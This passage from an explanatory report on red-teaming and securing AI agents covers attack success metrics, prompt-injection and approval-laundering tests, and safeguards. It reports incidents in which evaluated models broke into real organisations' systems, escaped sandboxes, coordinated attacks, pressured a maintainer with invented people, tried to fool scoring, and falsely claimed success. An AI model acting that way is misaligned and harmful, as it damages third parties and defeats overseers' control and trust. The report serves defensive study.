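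The overall success rate may also overstate how well AgentXploit would do on a typical project. One project supplied 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities. In the run the researchers broke down by project, AgentXploit succeeded on 19 of those 22 but only 24 of the other 50. The vulnerabilities were already public, so some may have been in the model's training data. Liang and colleagues tested for this by renaming and moving the code in 20 tasks. The share of routes found fell only slightly, from 71.7% to 68.3%, so the Analyzer wasn't relying much on familiar names, though it could still have recognised the underlying logic.

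The Codex results also show why testers need an independent check. In 92 of its 216 runs with the standard budget, Codex declared that it had finished, but the checking program found no successful attack. Counting these runs as successes would have raised its success rate from 38% to 81%.

### Measuring how far a failed attack got

Many tests record only whether the attacker reached the final goal. Suppose the goal is to make the accounts agent look up the suppliers, read their bank details and email those details outside the company. One planted instruction has no effect, while another gets the agent as far as reading the bank details. Both attacks count as failures, although the second came much closer to working.

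*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) presents TrajRed, a framework that improves attacks by using the target agent's trajectory, the sequence of what it read and did. A language model first adapts general attack strategies to the task. TrajRed then runs the agent and compares its trajectory with a list of the tool calls that the attack needs. An attack that gets the agent further along the list guides the next round, even if it fails. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal.

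Researchers tested TrajRed on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks in which the testers already know where an attacker can plant text. On the tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat program, TrajRed succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best automatic alternative they tested. The attacker could plant text in only one place and couldn't intervene once the agent had started. These limits are realistic, but the testers also knew which tool calls the attack needed, which an outsider might have to guess.

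Zhu and Yang also found that some weaker agents appeared safer partly because they couldn't carry out the attacker's task. Upgrading such an agent to a more capable model could make it both more useful and more dangerous, so a company should repeat its tests after an upgrade.

TrajGuard, a defence from the same researchers, monitors for behaviour that resembles dangerous trajectories found in testing. It reduced TrajRed's success rate to zero, but this result may not last, because an attacker who knew about TrajGuard might look for a trajectory that testing had not found.

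Liang and colleagues also used AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the target, and their results show why a success rate has to be read alongside its test conditions. On the Slack tasks, simple handwritten attacks worked 92.4% of the time, far more often than even TrajRed did in Zhu and Yang's tests. The two teams used different target models and procedures, so the higher rate doesn't mean the handwritten attacks were better. AISI reported from earlier testing exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

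### Repeated attempts and clean results

As the example with 20 invoices showed, repetition can make an unlikely attack likely to succeed. At a success rate of 2% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} = 0.64$$

A tester who tried the attack once or twice would probably have reported that the agent was safe.

Now suppose that testers make 50 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, they can ask what rate would produce 50 failures in a row only 5% of the time:

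$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} = 0.058$$

At 95% confidence, the testers can therefore say only that the rate is below about 6%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so they would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

If each attempt had a 5.8% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Fifty clean runs therefore can't rule out that a persistent attacker would almost certainly get in.

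These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attackers can learn from their failures. On AgentDojo, the Exploiter succeeded on 48.0% of tasks at the start and on 79.2% after 50 rounds of revision. When it couldn't see the target's responses and actions, it reached only 69.1%.

But some tasks also resist attack much better than others. If an attack had a 48% chance of succeeding on every task in each round, ten rounds would have broken 99.9% of them. Even with feedback, the Exploiter still hadn't broken about a fifth after 50 rounds. Similarly, an average success rate of 2% could mean that every task is slightly vulnerable, or that one task in 50 is completely vulnerable and the others are safe. Repeating the attack on a single task helps the attacker in the first case but not in the second. Testers can distinguish these cases by repeating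 the same attack on the same task, but not by attacking each task once.

The 64% figure also assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender.

### When a test harms outsiders

A test of a capable agent can harm people outside the test. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of these runs, grouped into three incidents.

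Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain shared the fictional target's name. It got into a database and could read several hundred rows of live data.
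- In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model continued the attack more often than not when Anthropic later restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

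None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to use only the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Stating the scope therefore helps, but testers also need a network that blocks access to all other systems.

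Anthropic's first search of its records also missed an incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January. Anthropic found it in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It also withdrew part of its original explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. It now thinks Claude was reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

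Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project in July was part of a wider incident at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted a hacking challenge across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

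AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July, but nobody had been watching the runs live. AISI is now introducing live monitoring. It is also checking that each task can be solved within its scope, because some instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe it had to go beyond that scope to solve the task.

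The OpenAI incident involved far more agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited a flaw in a shared service to get online. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the scoring system.

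According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test but advised that the run didn't need to stop. A company that tests its own agents should therefore decide in advance what will end a test and who can end it.

### Why the incident rates can't be compared

Incidents occurred in 0.004% of the runs in Anthropic's original review and 8.2% of AISI's runs. The two organisations counted different things under different conditions, so these rates do not show that AISI's tests were about 2,000 times as dangerous.

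| | Anthropic's original review | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Runs that got into real organisations' systems | Runs with any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | Agents that joined one attack |
| Count | 6 runs | 10 runs | About 700 agents |
| Out of | 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet | 122 runs of one evaluation | Tens of thousands of agents |
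| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Blocked until agents got around the controls |
| Contact between agents | None | Some agents reused accounts that others had left behind | A shared message board |

Anthropic's total includes runs in which Claude may or may not have had a working internet connection, while AISI's agents all had one. AISI also counted failed attempts, so its most serious case, the rejected malicious code, would not have met Anthropic's definition.

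The 8.2% figure also depends on the mix of models AISI tested. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

AISI's ten runs were also not independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI's 700 agents were even less independent. They recruited each other, so they are better treated as one very large incident. METR's counts are also approximate, because the investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the material.

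### Are the headline cases too contrived?

All three organisations had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of these models. Anthropic later found that its cyber classifiers would have stopped the three incidents in its original review. These cases therefore may not show what a customer's agent would do.

People usually defend testing without safeguards by pointing out that attackers also try to get around them. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* explains that AISI disabled the filters to find out whether attackers who got past them could misuse the models. This is a good reason to run such tests, but a company that wants to know how often its own agent will misbehave has to test it as it will run, with its safeguards on.

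Critics can also object that the tests put agents under pressure. Several of the headline cases involved impossible tasks. Irregular's MegaCorp agents were ordered not to accept failure, and there are no published figures for how often they then misbehaved. For compromised agents, a good reply is that a failure's rarity in normal work offers little protection. If an agent leaks bank details only in response to one peculiar sentence, an attacker can search for that sentence and use it every time.

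The reply is much weaker for misbehaving agents, because nobody is searching for the conditions that trigger the misbehavior. But those conditions can arise by accident. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into a shared internal service to get internet access, although the task had nothing to do with hacking.

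Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Security companies benefit from alarming results, while AI developers may prefer explanations that make their models look safe. Anthropic's July account was more favourable to its models than its later one. Outside reviewers can have conflicts too. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. METR also says that, when writing and editing the report, it tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

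These interests give more reason to doubt the interpretations than to doubt that the events happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's test had broken its rules. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check its interpretation of that run.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues more broadly that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the organisations and systems around them. It says red teaming shouldn't be a contest to collect clever "gotcha" results, and that the exercise is only for show if nobody acts on the findings. It also cites research that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Anthropic's incidents fit this description, since Claude got in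 through weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login.

A contrived test can reveal an ordinary fault. If testers use an unlikely instruction to make an agent find an administrator's password, the company should still remove the password from where the agent found it. It should then repeat the attack to check that it now fails, and the normal tasks to check that the agent can still do its job.

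## Which safeguards limit what one agent can do?

A company can restrict what an agent reads, what it can access, which tools it can combine, where it can send data and what it can do without approval. The company can also prepare to cut off the agent's access quickly. No single restriction blocks every attack path, so a company needs a combination that blocks each path it knows about at some point. Security agencies recommend most of these safeguards, but there is much less evidence of how well they work against a rogue agent or how much useful work they prevent.

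### Recommended and tested safeguards

Official advice differs on what companies should entrust to an agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Letting an accounts agent read suppliers' bank details would go against that advice.

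The NCSC helped write that guidance, but its own interim advice from August 2026 leaves more to each organisation's judgement. The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, then choose controls to match (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). It plans to replace this advice with formal guidance (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In an earlier post, the NCSC said an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

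*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a concept paper for a possible project. It consists mostly of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and whether existing standards need to change.

Experiments are scarcer than advice. Goel repeated each of his four tests with a simple safeguard in place and recorded both unsafe behaviour and completed tasks. Each figure is out of ten runs:

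| Safeguard | Unsafe runs: without it | With it | Tasks completed: without it | With it | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering injected instructions out of files | 9 | 5 | 10 | 10 | +3,219 seconds |
| Removing secrets from the agent's environment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | +23 seconds |
| Allowing only the tools the task needs | 4 | 0 | 7 | 6 | +36 seconds |
| Checking pipeline scripts against a policy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −208 seconds |

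Limiting the agent's secrets, tools or scripts each prevented leaks in all ten runs. When what the agent read was filtered, secrets still leaked in five of ten runs, down from nine. With so few runs, zero leaks means only that the true leak rate is probably below about 26%, and the drop from nine to five could be chance. Goel also doesn't report trying new attacks designed to get around the safeguards.

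The safeguards barely reduced the amount of work agents completed here, but the tasks were artificial and needed little access. Goel cautions that agents in larger deployments may need broader authority for legitimate work. Other defences, such as Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol, have reduced completed work much more.

### What the agent reads

The most direct response to planted text is to filter it out before it reaches the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, advises against relying on filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also tells companies to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

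Goel's results support this caution. His filter performed poorly because the injected instructions were part of material the agent needed for its task, which made them hard to tell apart from legitimate content. When the filter removed something, the agent kept retrying, which added about 54 minutes.

A filter that checks text only when it arrives can miss an attack that develops later. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing defences protect one point in an agent's operation, while attacks such as memory poisoning can span several. It recommends separate protections for the agent's plugins, inputs, memory, plans and actions. OpenClaw's users can weaken some of these protections by turning off the sandbox or the check on who published a plugin.

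A company can sometimes avoid the problem by withholding free text from the model. To find overdue invoices, the accounts agent needs only the supplier, the amount and the due date, so the harness could leave out the comments field. Ordinary software can check that an amount is a number and that a due date is a date, which leaves little room in those fields for an instruction. Without the comments, the agent would miss a note that the supplier had agreed to wait for payment, which may be acceptable. This approach won't work for an agent that summarises email, because that agent has to read free text.

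### What the agent may access

Most companies give an agent one set of credentials for all its work, but they could give it a separate credential for each task. When an employee asks about one supplier's overdue invoices, the harness would request a token that lets the agent read only that supplier's invoices and expires after five minutes. If the agent then followed planted instructions to look up other suppliers' bank details, the accounting system would refuse the request, whatever the reason for it, because the token wouldn't cover those details.

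This is close to Hardy's idea of a capability. It works only if something other than the model decides what the token covers before the model reads any outside text. If the model could choose its own token, an attacker could get it to request a broader one. The main drawback is that some requests are hard to translate into permissions in advance. For example, nobody can say exactly which records an agent will need to explain why travel costs rose last year.

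Goel recommends a simpler version, called an on-behalf-of token, for agents that serve many people. It gives the agent the permissions of the employee who made the request, so a developer who can't open a code repository can't open it through the agent either. It wouldn't have protected the Project Alpha budget if the user was entitled to see it. Goel rates these tokens medium to high for security and medium for the agent's autonomy, but this is his judgement and he didn't test them.

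The NCSC's interim advice also says that each agent should have its own identity, separate from any person's, so that the company can limit and trace its access. It suggests keeping credentials away from the agent by using a proxy, a separate program that receives the agent's requests, adds the key and forwards them to the service. A hijacked agent could still make harmful requests through the proxy, but it couldn't send the key to an attacker to use elsewhere. In the nearest test of this idea, Goel removed secrets from the environment, which stopped all the leaks without reducing the number of tasks completed.

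Credentials that expire quickly are useful to a thief for less time. In the Drift breach, attackers took data from Salesforce for at least ten days. Tokens that expired after an hour would have limited the theft if the attackers had copied them only once, but not if they could keep collecting new ones from Drift's systems. Quick expiry also does little against a hijacked agent that needs only a minute to find the bank details and email them.

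Companies also need to check an agent's permissions before each action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the agent still relies on the original permission decision, the attacker can use the agent to make sensitive changes to customer accounts. Repeating the check before each action would fix this, but it adds a small delay and requires the permission system to run at all times.

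NIST's project might eventually help with these decisions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project could use attribute-based access control, which bases each decision on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. This allows finer distinctions than a fixed list of permissions, but the company still has to write the rules.

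### Which tools may be combined

The web experiment by Rall and colleagues showed that restricting each tool separately doesn't prevent an agent from combining two harmless ones. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier can't look up other suppliers' bank details, so an agent that has just read a supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to either.

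Suppose an agent reads the Project Alpha budget and then opens a malicious web page. Removing its access to the budget at that point would be too late, because the figures are already in the model's input. The harness would also have to stop the agent from sending anything out, including requests for further web pages. The rule therefore has to cover both what the agent can look up and where it can send data it has already read.

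Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent a lot of ordinary work. The accounts agent couldn't compare an invoice with the company's purchase order, because the supplier can't see the company's internal records. A company could reduce this problem by splitting the job between two models. The first, with no tools, would read the invoice and fill in a form with the amount, date and order number. The second would have access to the purchase orders but would be given only the form, not the invoice. The invoice could still contain a false amount, but an attacker would find it much harder to use it to give the second model instructions.

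David C reports no measurements for this rule, but he cites 2025 research by a team at Google and ETH, which he describes as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through a system's design. More broadly, he advises relying on safeguards that don't use a language model, because a model that checks another may be open to the same deception.

Goel's policy check is the closest thing to a test of combined actions. In his experiment, the check examined the pipeline script, which can chain many steps together, before the agent could run it. All the leaks stopped, and the runs got shorter because the agent spent less time trying out tools. However, the check was tested on only one artificial scenario. A company with hundreds of legitimate scripts would need a much longer policy, and Goel notes that mistakes in a policy can block real work or create new weaknesses.

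### Where data may go

An agent can't steal data for an outsider without a way to send it out. The NCSC recommends blocking an agent's network connections by default and allowing only those it needs. If the agent requests any other connection, a proxy can hold the request until a person approves it. Turner describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to a setup in which the model runs on the organisation's own computers with no outside connections.

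Such a list would have stopped the leak in Rall and colleagues' test, as long as the researchers' server wasn't on it. The agent would still have followed the hidden instructions and read the budget, but its request to the server would have failed. Network limits are therefore especially useful when other defences have already failed. For the accounts agent, the equivalent is an email tool that can send messages only to colleagues and addresses in the supplier register, provided the agent can't edit the register.

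Limiting an agent to approved connections hinders some jobs more than others. An accounts agent may need only a few connections, while an agent that researches competitors has to visit sites nobody can list in advance. Having a person approve each new site would make the research agent very slow.

An attacker can also send data through a permitted service, for example by opening an account on a popular file-sharing site if the list includes one. In TrendAI's first demonstration, the stolen secrets went into a comment on a support ticket, so they never left by an unusual route. Companies sometimes add a filter that searches outgoing text for secrets. The filter is easy to install, but Goel thinks it treats the symptoms. The agents at MegaCorp got past one by disguising the password.

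The NCSC advises running agents in sandboxes but warns that an agent might find a flaw in its sandbox and escape, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they used a flaw in a shared service to get online. There don't seem to be any published figures on how much these measures reduce successful attacks on company agents, or how many tasks fail as a result.

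### Which actions need approval

Requiring a person's approval can stop a harmful action even if every earlier safeguard has failed, but it is hard to decide how often to ask. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this as a dilemma, because people start approving requests by reflex when they see too many, but asking too rarely leaves room for irreversible damage.

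The paper proposes sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The accounts agent could read an invoice freely, could never delete the payment history, and would need approval to change a supplier's bank details. Some actions are easy to misclassify. Sending an email, for example, can't be reliably undone, even though it seems routine.

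*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys other ways to reduce the number of approval requests. Some systems group related actions into one decision. Others let the agent ask for help when its confidence is low. This might catch ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor defence against an attacker because a hijacked agent may be highly confident. A few systems also let the person correct the details of an action before approving it, which avoids a second request.

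Goel, who didn't test human approval, rates it high for security but low for autonomy. It causes longer delays than any other safeguard he considers.

### A valid approval for the wrong action

A careful approver offers little protection if their approval also works for something they never approved. Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, found this weakness in the simulated office services of an OpenClaw security competition. They acted as an attacker who could write the agent's task and add a skill, but couldn't change the model or the services.

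The attack used only ordinary steps. The agent requested a protected document, and the document service refused with a hint that the request needed an authorisation. The agent then asked a separate approval service for access, named a particular user as the approver, and received a token. When it repeated the request with the token attached, the document service accepted it.

The token was genuine, but it covered document access only in broad terms. The records of the runs show no check that the named approver had authority over the specific document or that the approval covered the specific action. The documents included one marked top secret and a confidential plan for layoffs.

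| Version of the test | Runs | Agent obtained and used a token | Agent completed the exact task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| One part of the instructions removed (four versions) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Tasks that didn't involve documents | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the one original run that fell short, the agent opened the document with the token but requested its access log instead of exporting the file. Shi and Mou also tried removing the added skill, the routine-sounding wording, the advice to seek approval and the instruction to stop afterwards. The attack still succeeded in all three runs of each version, so the service's refusal message alone was apparently enough to make it work.

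The study covers three document tasks in one simulated system, so it can't show how common this flaw is in real companies. The attacker also wrote the agent's task, which is a stronger position than that of someone who can only plant text in an invoice. The study is still good evidence that an agent may treat getting an approval as just another step in finishing the job.

### Tying an approval to one action

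Shi and Mou argue that an approval should be valid only for a particular combination of six things:

$$C = (u, p, r, a, d, q)$$

These are the requester, the approver, the resource, the action, the destination and the purpose. Suppose a finance manager approves a payment, and planted text then makes the accounts agent change where the money goes:

| | What the manager approved | What the agent sends to the payment system |
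|---|---|---|
| Requester (*u*) | The accounts agent | The accounts agent |
| Approver (*p*) | The finance manager | The finance manager |
| Resource (*r*) | Invoice 1042 | Invoice 1042 |
| Action (*a*) | Pay £4,200 | Pay £4,200 |
| Destination (*d*) | The supplier's usual account | An account the attacker controls |
| Purpose (*q*) | Settle an overdue invoice | Settle an overdue invoice |

A payment system that checks only whether the approval is genuine would send the money to the attacker, but one that compares all six details would refuse. The purpose is probably the least useful detail to compare, since a hijacked agent can repeat the approved wording.

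The payment system has to make this comparison itself, because only the system that performs the action has the final details. The agent can't be trusted to make it, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls what it claims to have checked. The approval service can't make it alone, because it receives the request before the agent acts, and the agent may later send something different.

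Circumstances can also change between the approval and the action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that the supporting evidence may expire, the company may replace its policy, or someone may alter the action after the review. If a colleague has already paid invoice 1042 by another route, the manager's approval should no longer authorize a payment.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a system called EffectMatch to limit what an agent can do with an approval. The application for approval lists the objects the agent may change, the changes it may make and what has to stay the same. The approval applies to that list and to the state of the system at the time, so it becomes invalid if a relevant detail changes. EffectMatch also marks the approval as used before the first step that has any effect, so the agent can't reuse it, for example to pay the same invoice twice.

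The person approving an action also needs to see what the agent will actually do, because an agent might describe a payment as routine while sending different details to the bank. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes an existing design, the Verifiable Action Card, that builds the approval request from the pending action itself and displays it in a part of the browser that the agent can't imitate. When the agent acts, the design checks that details such as the recipient and the amount still match what the person approved.

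Shi and Mou didn't test their proposed fix. Strict matching would also cancel approvals after harmless changes. If a supplier corrected an invoice by a few pence, the manager would have to approve it again, and managers who get more requests approve more of them without checking. Matching also wouldn't help if the attacker had already replaced the supplier's bank details in the company's records. The manager would see and approve the wrong account, and the payment would match the approval.

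### Stopping the agent and keeping records

The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's program may not be enough, so the agency also recommends being able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. In one OpenClaw test by Yao and colleagues, the agent created a scheduled job that could have kept running after the agent stopped. Any access tokens the agent had already sent to an attacker would also keep working until they expired or the company cancelled them.

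A company has to notice a problem before it can stop it. The NCSC recommends storing the agent's transcripts with records of its network traffic and access to other systems, and being able to examine them in almost real time. David C suggests paying particular attention to failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed.

The agent shouldn't be able to change these records. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to write files. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The NCSC advises storing logs so that nobody can alter them, where possible. However, even complete logs may show nothing suspicious, as happened with Indexer.

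The July 2026 incident at AISI shows both the value and the limits of monitoring. An alarm went off because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. But the agent had already been misbehaving for three days before the alarm.

A shutdown helps much more against slow attacks than fast ones. If it takes ten minutes to notice and stop an agent, a network takeover that needs 15 hours will probably fail, while a theft that needs one minute will already be over. Monitoring takes up staff time, and the transcripts may contain the data the company is trying to protect. The NCSC suggests that organisations start by running agents during office hours, when people are available to intervene, and move to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.
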